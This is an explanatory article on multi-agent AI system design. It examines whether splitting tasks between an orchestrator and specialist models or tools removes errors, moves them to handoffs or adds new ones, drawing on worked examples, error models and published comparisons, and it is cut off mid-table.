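# Does splitting work between an orchestrator and specialist tools reduce errors or just move them?

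## What are orchestrators and specialists, and what would it mean to move an error?

A compound AI system answers a request using several interacting parts, such as language models, search engines, databases and ordinary programs, rather than a single call to one model. In many such systems, one language model, the orchestrator, divides the task, hands out the parts and assembles the final answer. Anything that receives work from it is a specialist. Some specialists are tools, which are programs that a model can call. Others are models, which research papers also call sub-agents, executors or workers. The usual alternative is a single agent, which is one model that does the whole task in one running record and calls any tools itself.

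Developers often divide work hoping to get fewer wrong answers. But dividing it adds handoffs that a single agent doesn't have, and mistakes can enter at any of them, so it can be hard to tell whether a system makes fewer errors or just makes them elsewhere. Most of the published experiments tested models from 2025. Stronger models have since surpassed these, so the measured error rates don't represent the AI of late 2026.

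Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, introduced the term "compound AI system" to describe how developers were getting their best results. For example, Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and then filtered them. ChatGPT Plus joined a language model to a web browser, a code interpreter and an image generator, and the model determined when to call each. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the other components and D the design that connects them. Two systems with identical models and tools can still differ in D, which determines what each part passes to the others.

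Some compound systems have no orchestrator because a programmer fixes the order of the steps in code. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses the name "orchestrator-workers" for systems in which a central model breaks down the task as it goes, delegates the pieces to other models and combines their results. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "pseudo-orchestration", in which the nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a division of the task that anyone could execute or check.

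### One request from start to finish

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon near the conference centre, for three nights from 12 March, under $600 in total and with free cancellation.

The orchestrator plans to find a hotel, work out the full price in dollars, compare it with the limit and reply. It can search with a general web search, a booking database or a travel model that has access to both, and it picks the travel model. It then writes a request with the place, dates and cancellation terms. The travel model reads a dozen pages and returns two lines saying that one hotel has a room at €170 a night with free cancellation. The orchestrator sends 3 × 170 to a calculator and gets 510. It looks up the exchange rate, $1.16 to the euro, and arrives at $591.60. It replies that the hotel fits the budget.

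Suppose the booking page also says that guests pay a city tax of €4 a night at the desk. The stay then costs €522, or $605.52, and the reply is wrong. The travel model still returns the correct room price and the calculator still multiplies correctly, but the line about the tax never reaches the orchestrator, and no part of the system reports a problem. This is a silent failure, a call that appears to succeed but returns wrong or incomplete content with no error message.

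The missing tax is only one of many ways for this request to go wrong.

| Step | An error that could enter there |
|---|---|
| Planning | The plan has no step for checking the cancellation terms |
| Choosing the specialist | The orchestrator picks general web search and gets last year's prices |
| Wording the request | The request leaves out the dates |
| The specialist's own work | The travel model reads the price of a different room |
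| Returning the result | The summary omits the tax |
| Reading the result | The orchestrator takes €170 as the price of the whole stay |
| Trusting it and replying | The orchestrator repeats a doubtful price without checking it |

A single agent runs some of these risks too. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* lists common mistakes that any model with tools can make: calling the wrong tool, calling the right one with the wrong inputs, making too few calls, and misreading the results. But a single agent doesn't rely on a summary passed from another agent. If it had opened the booking page itself, it would have seen the page's full text, including the tax line, though it might still have overlooked that line.

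### Tokens, context and handoffs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output: its instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. Context is a scarce resource because models recall its contents less accurately as it grows longer, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot.

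For a tool call, the developer first lists the available tools and the form of input each one takes. The model then writes a structured request with a tool's name and inputs. A separate program carries out the operation, because the model never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The output goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and continues. In the Lisbon case, the model writes out the sum to be calculated, and the result, 510, appears in its context.

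A handoff happens when one part passes a request, a result or the state of the task to another. Some developers use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it only when control of the conversation moves to the specialist, and calls arrangements like the Lisbon one, where a manager keeps responsibility for the reply, "agents as tools". The broad sense is better for studying errors because information can go missing under either arrangement.

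Usually, little information passes between two models. According to Anthropic's documentation for building agents with its Claude Code software, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context, and the parent passes it only one written prompt. That prompt has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the sub-agent needs. Only the sub-agent's final message returns to the parent, which may summarise it in its own reply. A sub-agent created as a "fork" instead starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

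*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the handoff between orchestrator and specialist explicit. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish. To delegate, it specifies an instruction, selected context, a set of tools and a model. The specialist works only from that instruction and context, and typically returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and error messages if the work failed.

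According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. A main reason for using sub-agents is to keep the rest out of the orchestrator's context, but this is also how a detail such as a line about a city tax can get lost.

### Calling a calculator and delegating to a model

A calculator is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, whereas a language model can respond to the same input in different ways. In an example from Anthropic, a model asked whether to bring an umbrella might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask which city the user means. An orchestrator that delegates to a second model can therefore get different responses to the same request.

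*A2A and MCP*, from the A2A Project, which develops a standard for communication between agents, recommends one protocol for tools and another for agents. Tools take structured inputs, behave predictably and often keep no memory between calls, while agents plan, keep track of a task over many exchanges and behave less predictably.

This changes where to look for a mistake. If the calculator returns 510 and the right figure was 522, the error was in the sum it received, which anyone can confirm by repeating the call. If the travel model returns the wrong price, the error may be in the request or in the model's own work, and a second run may give another answer. An advantage of delegating to a model is that it might reply that the sum leaves out the tax, which a calculator can't do. Databases and search engines fall between the two, since they can follow a query exactly and still return an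 outdated record.

### Removed, moved and added errors

Suppose a single agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 20. A developer then splits the work between an orchestrator and specialists and runs the same tasks again. Of the 20 tasks that failed, 12 now succeed and 8 still fail, 5 of them now because of an error at a handoff. Nine tasks that used to succeed now fail.

| | Split system succeeds | Split system fails | Total |
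|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent succeeds | 71 | 9 (added) | 80 |
| Single agent fails | 12 (removed) | 8 (5 moved, 3 as before) | 20 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Splitting the work removed 12 errors, moved 5 to another part of the system, and added 9 that a single agent would have avoided. The number of failures fell by only 3, from 20 to 17, although 21 tasks changed outcome and 5 more still failed but in a different way.

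Researchers who study model updates already track most of these counts. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from wrong to right a positive flip and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new system's errors that would not have happened without the change. Here that share is 9 out of 17, or 53%. Neither kind of flip covers a moved error, because the answer is wrong both before and after the change.

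Comparisons of real runs show both kinds of flip. The software-engineering study *BOAD* (2025) found single agents that edited code far outside the bug, or fixed it in one place and missed another. A team with a separate specialist for locating the fault reduced both problems. In a minority of cases, the team failed where the single agent had succeeded, because errors in a sub-agent's unchecked output spread to the rest of the work. In an example from *MiroFlow* (2026), one agent added an error by drawing a wrong conclusion from a low-resolution image. The next agent may lack the details needed to doubt that conclusion, whereas a single agent still has them in its record and can correct itself.

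Moving an error can matter even if the task still fails. The error is easier to catch if it now occurs at a handoff where a program can compare the dates in the request with the dates in the result. It may also become more or less harmful. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a customer-service team that converted some failures into inaction or an exhausted budget, without measurably reducing the wrongful changes it made to the database. Doing nothing about a refund is less harmful than paying it to the wrong person.

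### What total accuracy and fault tracing leave out

In the count above, accuracy rose from 80% to 83%. It would have risen by the same amount if splitting had fixed 3 tasks and broken none, or fixed all 20 and broken 17. A good check on the 17 broken tasks could bring the second system close to perfect, but it would not help the first, which broke none. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a small change in the overall score combined large changes in opposite directions. With the model DeepSeek-Flash, one team's average score for progress on the tasks was 24%, against 22% for the single agent. The team scored higher on project tasks, 46% against 32%, but lower on finance tasks, 8% against 31%.

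Some of the flips in any such table are due to chance. If an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task runs twice on the same 100 tasks, on average 16 tasks will go from right to wrong and another 16 from wrong to right. That is more than in the worked count, even though the agent hasn't changed. Real tasks flip less often because many are reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model, but a single run of each system is still weak evidence. Yang and Shi ran every task three times. A team also often uses more tokens than a single agent, and the extra tokens alone may improve its answers. A budget-matched comparison gives both systems the same amount of a stated resource.

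Fault tracing starts with failed runs, and where it places the origin of an error depends partly on the definition used. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. In the Lisbon case, either a request that asked for taxes or a fuller summary would probably have fixed the answer, so the decisive error is the request, which came first. When no single correction would be enough, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

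Even a perfect trace of the split system's failures would not show whether splitting the work reduced errors or moved them. Suppose all 9 added errors in the worked count arose at handoffs. The trace would then show 14 of the 17 failures at handoffs, but the split would have caused only 9 of them, because a single agent would have failed the other 5 tasks anyway. The 12 removed errors would not appear in the trace at all, because the split system completed those tasks. To separate removed, moved and added errors, someone has to run both systems on the same tasks, compare the outcomes task by task, and trace the failures of both.

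### Calibration

All these counts require knowing the right answers. The orchestrator in the Lisbon case doesn't know them, so when a price comes back it has to act on an estimate of how likely the price is to be correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual definition, that among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct, or Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p.

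Suppose a specialist gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. A well-calibrated specialist would get about 90 right at that confidence, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The orchestrator receives 30 wrong answers instead of the 10 or so that the stated confidence implies. If the orchestrator checks only answers with confidence below 80%, it checks none of them.

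Measured gaps between confidence and accuracy can be similar in size. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were also overconfident on whole programming tasks.

Good calibration is not enough either. If the specialist got 70 of its 100 answers right and gave each one 70% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator still wouldn't know which 30 to check. Asking a second model helps only if the two models tend to fail on different cases. A second travel model that summarised the same booking page might also leave out the tax and return €170, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the price was right. Failures that tend to occur in several parts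 of a system on the same case are called correlated failures.

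## Why might splitting a task reduce errors, and why might it add them?

Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, a task of L steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^L. With a 1% failure rate per step, a task of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, but a task of 100 steps only about 37%. Cutting the failure rate per step to 0.1% raises the success rate of the 100-step task to about 90%.

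Dividing the chain among several agents doesn't make it shorter. If five agents each do 20 of the 100 steps at 99% reliability, each completes its own part about 82% of the time, so the whole chain still succeeds about 37% of the time (0.82^5). Splitting therefore reduces errors only if it makes individual steps more reliable or mistakes easier to catch. It also adds handoffs that can fail. If each of the four handoffs succeeds 98% of the time, the overall success rate drops from 37% to 34%.

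The formula assumes that failures are independent. In practice they often cluster on hard tasks. Because one failure is enough to spoil a task, more tasks succeed when failures cluster than the formula predicts.

### Two opposing effects

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the decision to split a task as a trade-off between two sources of error. The attention tax is the extra error from working with a fuller context. A single agent carries the record of the whole task, so its later steps are less reliable, while a new agent starts with a short context. The handoff tax is the error from working with a summary, which may leave out something the new agent needs.

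How much irrelevant text increases a model's errors can depend on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave 100 arithmetic word problems to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of them. The model got the arithmetic wrong 5.5% of the time with no added text and 6.0% with the most. But the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. The number was still right in 47 of those 51 responses, though a program looking for the answer line would have failed on all of them.

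To compare the two costs, Anchan and Sen define the cost of a step as

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)),

where c is the number of tokens in the context, ε(c) is the probability of failure at that length, and log is the natural logarithm. Taking logarithms turns a product of success rates into a sum of costs. If the costs add up to G, the task succeeds with probability e^(−G). For small failure rates, g is almost the same as ε (a 1% failure rate costs 0.01005), so G is roughly the number of errors to expect.

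Suppose the task description takes c₀ tokens and each step adds k more. At step t, a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context. Now suppose a new agent takes over at every step, starting from a summary of s tokens. Its context is always c₀ + s + k tokens, and each handoff has an extra cost h. The first agent needs no summary, so both systems have the same cost at step 1. Splitting wins when, summing over steps t = 2 to L,

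Σ [g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)] > (L − 1)h.

The left side is the extra cost of carrying the full record, and the right side is the cost of all the handoffs.

If context length has no effect on errors, the left side is zero and splitting never reduces errors. If the failure rate rises with context but levels off early, using a separate agent for every step may never be worthwhile. Giving each agent several steps might be, because each agent needs only one handoff and benefits from a shorter context on all its steps.

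### A worked example

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume that g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c and use a handoff penalty of 0.02, which means a handoff has about a 2% chance of ruining the task. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

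At transaction t, the single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so its cost is

0.002 + 0.000005 × (1,000 + 400t) = 0.007 + 0.002t.

This comes to 0.009 at the first transaction and 0.207 at the hundredth, which correspond to failure rates of about 1% and 19%. An agent that starts from a summary always has 1,700 tokens in its context. The value for its step is 0.0105, and the handoff raises it to 0.0305.

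The single agent's cost per step passes 0.0305 at the 12th transaction. Splitting isn't ahead overall at that point, because the earlier handoffs cost more than they saved. Over a ledger of L transactions, splitting saves a total of

Σ (0.002t − 0.0235) = (L − 1) × [0.001 × (L + 2) − 0.0235],

again summing from t = 2 to L. This is positive when L is more than 21.5, so splitting first wins at 22 transactions.

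Handing off after every transaction is not the best way to split this task, though. With a cost that rises in a straight line with slope λ, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/λk), which is 4.5 here. The same formulas give these chances of getting the whole ledger right:

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
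| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

In this example, splitting both removes errors and adds them. Over 50 transactions, the single agent makes about 2.9 errors. With a new agent for every transaction, the total falls to about 1.5, of which handoffs account for 1.0. The single agent completes far fewer ledgers than the split system, but someone who traced the split system's errors might still conclude that splitting was a mistake, because about two thirds of those errors occur at handoffs. With five transactions per agent, the total is about 0.9, of which handoffs account for 0.2.

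Splitting also can't remove the errors an agent makes with a short context. The best of the three systems gets only 16% of the 100-transaction ledgers right.

### A test on generated ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran gpt-oss-20b on ledgers they generated. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000, and the model had to report the new balance after every transaction. Some transactions reversed or released one from 3 to 12 steps earlier and identified it only by ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the note it had received.

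The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the split system, a new agent took over every five transactions. The outgoing agent wrote it a note with the current balance, any amounts on hold and the last 12 transactions. The agents worked in a chain, without an orchestrator, so there was one handoff between each agent and the next. An orchestrator that sends out a request and gets back a result has two handoffs for every piece of work.

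The single agent's error rate rose with context length, from 2.7% of steps with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. The increase was much steeper than in the arithmetic test, where the added text was irrelevant. On the ledgers, each step depended on what came before.

Anchan and Sen used 100 other ledgers to measure the handoff penalty. They ran 12 transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a new agent that had only a note. The new agents got 2.0% of steps wrong, compared with 5.2% in the same conversation, but they also had much shorter contexts. After adjusting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated a penalty of 0.036 per handoff. The 95% interval was wide, from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no penalty.

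The model predicted from these measurements that splitting would start to do better at 10 transactions. Anchan and Sen compared its predictions with results on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The scores below exclude percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. A ledger counts as a success if all the other steps are right and every note passes on the balance correctly.

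| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split system, predicted | Split system, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system did better at every length, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. It also got the final balance right more often: 64% against 49% at 20 transactions, 18% against 4% at 50, and 10% against 0% at 100.

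The split system's results test the model better than the single-agent results in the table, because Anchan and Sen estimated the effect of context length from those same single-agent runs. They also settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete, so the model's figures are not advance predictions.

The experiment did not test the predicted point at which splitting starts to help, 10 transactions, because all three task lengths were above it. The uncertainty range for that prediction runs from 6 to 27, so even 20 transactions might be too few. Both systems had the same token allowance per step, but the notes did not count toward it. The split system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions and about the same number at 100. The experiment also covers only one task and one small model. If a stronger model loses less accuracy as its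 context fills, the predicted point would come at a longer task length.

### Why a single agent might be expected to win

There is also a theoretical argument that splitting can't help. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team passes on. The messages come from the context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

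I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

In the Lisbon example, C is the booking page and M is the two-line summary without the city tax. Someone with the whole page could always write the summary and answer from that alone. So the lowest error rate achievable with the page is no higher than the lowest achievable with the summary.

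Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version. They consider any network of agents in which messages never travel in a loop. Let E be all the information that enters the network from outside, including the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results. Let V(E) be the lowest expected loss that an ideal decision maker with all of E could achieve, where the loss measures how bad a wrong decision is. If A is the network's final action and ℓ is any bounded loss, then

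E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(E),

where E[·] on the left is an average over cases. The proof is short. The network's action depends only on the outside information and some random choices unrelated to the answer, so the central decision maker could simulate the whole network and do the same thing.

The central decision maker in this theorem also sees every tool result that the network obtained. A team with a search engine might easily beat a single agent without one, but the gain would come from the search results, not the division of work. Ao and colleagues point out that many comparisons change the tools or the retrieved text along with the number of agents, and so can't separate the two effects.

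They also show that the loss a handoff causes for an ideal decision maker depends on how far the message changes the probabilities they would assign to the possible answers. A one-line message causes no loss if it leaves those probabilities unchanged, while a long summary that omits the tax can cause a large one. With logarithmic scoring, the losses from successive handoffs add up, so an extra handoff never improves the best achievable result.

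An agent that checks work by rereading the same record can't improve on the best decision the record allows, but one that gets new information can, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

Ao and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using two models from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents in a chain and to 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. o4-mini's accuracy fell from 89.9% on its own to 37.0% with three agents in a chain.

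These falls are weak evidence about ordinary systems, because only the first agent saw the question, whereas an orchestrator usually keeps the user's request. In the three-agent version, the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it, and the others saw only the previous agent's message. The comparison between types of message is more useful. On 50 of the questions, three-agent chains got 58.1% right when they passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each option.

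A lookup tool greatly improved GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy when the model lacked the relevant information. On questions about 200 invented entities, it got 24.3% right without the tool and 82.7% right with it. Access to Wikipedia did not help on the MMLU questions, most of which the model could already answer. It got 90.7% right without Wikipedia and 87.2% right with it.

### What the theory assumes

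Both arguments depend on the assumption that a central agent uses everything in its context perfectly, however long the context is. Tran and Kiela state this assumption and also consider what happens without it. If a model takes in only a degraded version of its context, the inequality still guarantees that the full context contains at least as much information as the messages, but not that the model's imperfect reading of it does. A good summary of a 50-page document might then be more useful to the model than the document itself.

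Tran and Kiela therefore expected teams to catch up as single agents got worse at using their context. In their experiments with equal reasoning budgets, single agents generally matched or beat teams.

This explains how the theorems can be correct even though the split system won on the ledgers. In Anchan and Sen's model, an agent uses context perfectly when g doesn't rise with c, and a single agent that does so is never worse than a split system. In their experiment, however, the single agent's failure rate rose steeply as its context filled.

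The theorems also leave out the difficulty of working out an answer. A calculator wouldn't help an ideal decision maker with 3 × 170, because the numbers already determine the result. A real model can get arithmetic wrong, and a calculator removes those errors without adding any facts about the hotel. A specialist can therefore help a real system either by adding new information or by processing the same information more reliably.

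### Gains that grow with longer tasks

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It describes a task by its depth d, the number of steps in sequence, and its width w, the number of different abilities each step requires. If each ability works with probability q, a step succeeds with probability s = q^w, and a single agent completes the task with probability s^d.

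The team has N agents, and all of them attempt every step. An aggregator then picks the right answer with probability r, provided at least one agent found it. In the form that the proofs use, the team succeeds with probability

(r × [1 − (1 − s)^N])^d.

If each of three agents gets a step right 90% of the time and r is 0.98, the team gets each step right 97.9% of the time. Over 10 steps, a single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 81%. Over 50 steps, the rates fall to 0.5% and 35%.

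Tang and colleagues prove that, whenever the team outperforms the single agent, its relative advantage grows with both depth and width. The ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's approaches (rN)^d as width grows, but rises without limit as depth grows. But these are relative gains, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% counts as much as a rise from 30% to 90%.

They tested this with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 900 maths problems and 2,500 writing tasks, using teams of four to six agents that debated their answers. On both, the teams' relative gain over a single agent increased with depth and width, and depth had the larger effect. The gains were larger in writing, where the quality of the text was similar but single agents more often failed to meet a requirement, such as including every keyword.

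This comparison gives the team a larger budget than the single agent. In the theory, the team makes N attempts at every step while the single agent makes one, so the team in the example above makes three times as many attempts, not counting the aggregator. The theory also assumes that the agents fail independently, which is unlikely when they are copies of one model.

More importantly, all the agents in this team work on the same problem and never hand parts of it to each other, so nothing is lost at handoffs. The single agent also doesn't get worse as its context fills. As Anchan and Sen argue, the theorem shows the value of repeated independent attempts and has little bearing on dividing a task.

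Later tests also give less reason to expect large gains from debate on harder problems. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested debate and two other multi-call methods on programming, chess and maths problems, using five open-weight models. Averaged across the models, the largest gain over a single call with a step-by-step prompt was 4.6 percentage points. The methods used about two to four times as many tokens as a plain single call, and the gains did not increase with difficulty. Leins and colleagues measured difficulty by how people perform on the problems, not by the number of steps, so their study doesn't test the theorem directly. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that, across 23 open-weight models, debate's gains disappeared when the single agent had the same budget.

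### Protecting the orchestrator's context

Some developers use specialists mainly to keep the orchestrator's context short. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, makes this case from experience. Garg was using Claude Code to restructure part of a program, with four sub-agents running at once. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The check returned the full transcript of a sub-agent's work, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status report. The same thing happened at a second check, and all of this text stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session.

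Garg argues that a sub-agent helps mainly by keeping material such as failed attempts, repeated file reads and intermediate reasoning out of the orchestrator's context, and that the time saved by working in parallel matters less. *SearchSwarm* (2026) gives a similar reason for delegating in long research tasks: when a task needs more information than one context can hold, separate agents can process it and return only condensed results.

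Garg calls this a belief, not a measurement. The transcripts were real, but the claim that they were the session's largest cost came from the orchestrator's own account. Garg also didn't measure whether the longer context led to more mistakes. The ledger experiment is better evidence that it can, though on a very different task.

Splitting work too finely duplicated effort in the same session. Two of the sub-agents were changing different files in the same part of the program, and each had to learn the same design and testing conventions before it could start. Garg recommends keeping tasks together when they need the same background knowledge. In a later session, Garg found that sub-agents didn't automatically receive the special instructions active for the orchestrator, which had to pass them on explicitly.

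Keeping the orchestrator's context short therefore conflicts with giving it enough information. In Anchan and Sen's model, a summary should get longer until an extra token would cause as many errors, by filling the context, as it prevents. In their experiment, longer notes seemed to prevent more errors than they caused. The estimated handoff cost fell from 0.077 with 137-token notes to 0.036 with 183 tokens and 0.015 with 255, although these estimates are as uncertain as the others. At the rate they measured for short contexts, the last 72 tokens would reduce the handoff cost by 0.021 and add only about 0.003 to the cost of the next five steps.

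A single agent can make the same trade-off by summarizing its work, clearing its context and continuing from the summary. In Anchan and Sen's model, this is the same as splitting the task, with the same benefit from a shorter context and the same risk of losing something in the summary. If a team beats a single agent that never clears its context, a single agent that does may get some of the same advantage.

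## Does one agent or a team make fewer errors when both get the same resources?

In June 2025, Anthropic reported large gains from a research assistant in which an orchestrator directs several sub-agents. The same month, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build such systems.

The research assistant's sub-agents search in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. This is a relative gain, so the single agent and the team could have scored 10% and 19%, or 50% and 95%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent failed after a slow, step-by-step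 search.

The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's engineers concluded that teams do well mostly because they use enough tokens on a problem. They also warned that most coding tasks suit teams poorly, because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel.

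Walden Yan, a co-founder of the coding company Cognition, argued against teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, a sub-agent that gets only a message about its own subtask may misread the task because it doesn't know what other agents have already decided. In Yan's example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one agent might draw a background that belongs in a different game while another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Yan recommended sharing the full record of the work. A later discussion, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compares the problem to a game of telephone.

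The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's sub-agents mostly read, and two agents can read different web pages without interfering with each other. Cognition's agents write code, where one agent's choices limit what the others can do. LangChain's *Harrison's In the Loop* also points out that both companies were trying to give each agent the context it needs.

### What the two companies have said since

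In April 2026, Cognition (2026) wrote that circumstances had changed and that Devin now included a few specific multi-agent arrangements. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), only one agent at a time does the writing in these arrangements. Other agents review the code, or a larger model helps a small, fast one with selected problems.

Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. In January 2026 it published a guide on when to use them, and gu-log (2026) summarizes its main argument as "most people don't need them". Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), published in April, recommends starting with the simplest design that could work. It suggests using an orchestrator with sub-agents for tasks that divide clearly into nearly independent parts, such as checking the security, tests and style of the same code. It also warns that important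 details often get lost after several handoffs through the orchestrator.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) explains when to merge sub-agents back into a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. This can improve quality as well as reduce cost and delay. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* ("Anthropic advises against a sprawl of sub-agents"), writes that many of the systems this advice is aimed at copy the company's organisation chart, with one sub-agent for invoices, one for shipping and one for returns, each built by a different department. Each department tests its own part, and nobody measures the overall result. One customer, which Anthropic did not name, found a single agent about twice as fast as its earlier team of sub-agents.

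Anthropic still uses large teams of agents for some work. In November 2026, it described a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

These accounts show what experienced developers have come to prefer, but they can't show whether dividing the work reduces errors. The 90.2% gain, for example, may come from dividing the work, using extra tokens, or both.

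### Why the single agent needs an equal budget

A team of five agents that works through three rounds makes about 15 model calls, while a single agent that answers once makes one. But a single model can also improve with more calls. The simplest method, self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one. Each answer is generated without access to the others, so any gain comes from repetition alone.

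In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) illustrates the problem with results from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one answer from a single model was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated their answers got 71.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points higher. A majority vote over the answers those agents gave before the debate got 74.7% and required less computation.

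*PACE* expresses this as

p_team − p_single = [p_team − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_single],

where p is accuracy, B is the team's budget, and f(B) is the best accuracy that the same models could reach on that budget without communicating. The first bracket is the effect of working as a team and the second is the effect of spending more. If the vote stands in for f(B), the 4.5 points divide into a loss of 3.1 from the debate and a gain of 7.6 from the extra answers. The true loss from debate may be larger, because some other way of spending the budget might beat the vote.

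A comparison can be useful even if the two budgets aren't exactly equal. To show that a team does better, the single agent must have at least as much of the resource as the team. A single agent that does as well with the same amount or less is enough to show that the team isn't better. The choice of which resource to equalise also matters. *PACE* lists six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate attempts, and calls to outside tools. A team working in parallel might finish sooner than a single agent but use more tokens.

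Some users may not care about equal budgets. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that teams perform better because they find useful ways to spend more tokens, and that many tasks are valuable enough to justify the cost. If a single agent runs out of useful things to do with its budget, a team may be the better choice even if it is less efficient. But developers should compare the team with other ways of spending the same money, such as voting, rather than with a single cheap attempt.

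### Five designs on six benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The paper's first versions covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one design, and the April 2026 version covers 260. The nine models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families, and newer models have since overtaken them all.

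The centralised design has an orchestrator, which works with the other agents over several rounds. In the independent design, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised design, the agents debate and reach a consensus. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange messages directly. All five designs had the same prompts, the same tools and the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team had to split its rounds among its agents.

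| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator (centralised) | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | Centralised, 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | Decentralised, 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | Decentralised, 66.4% |
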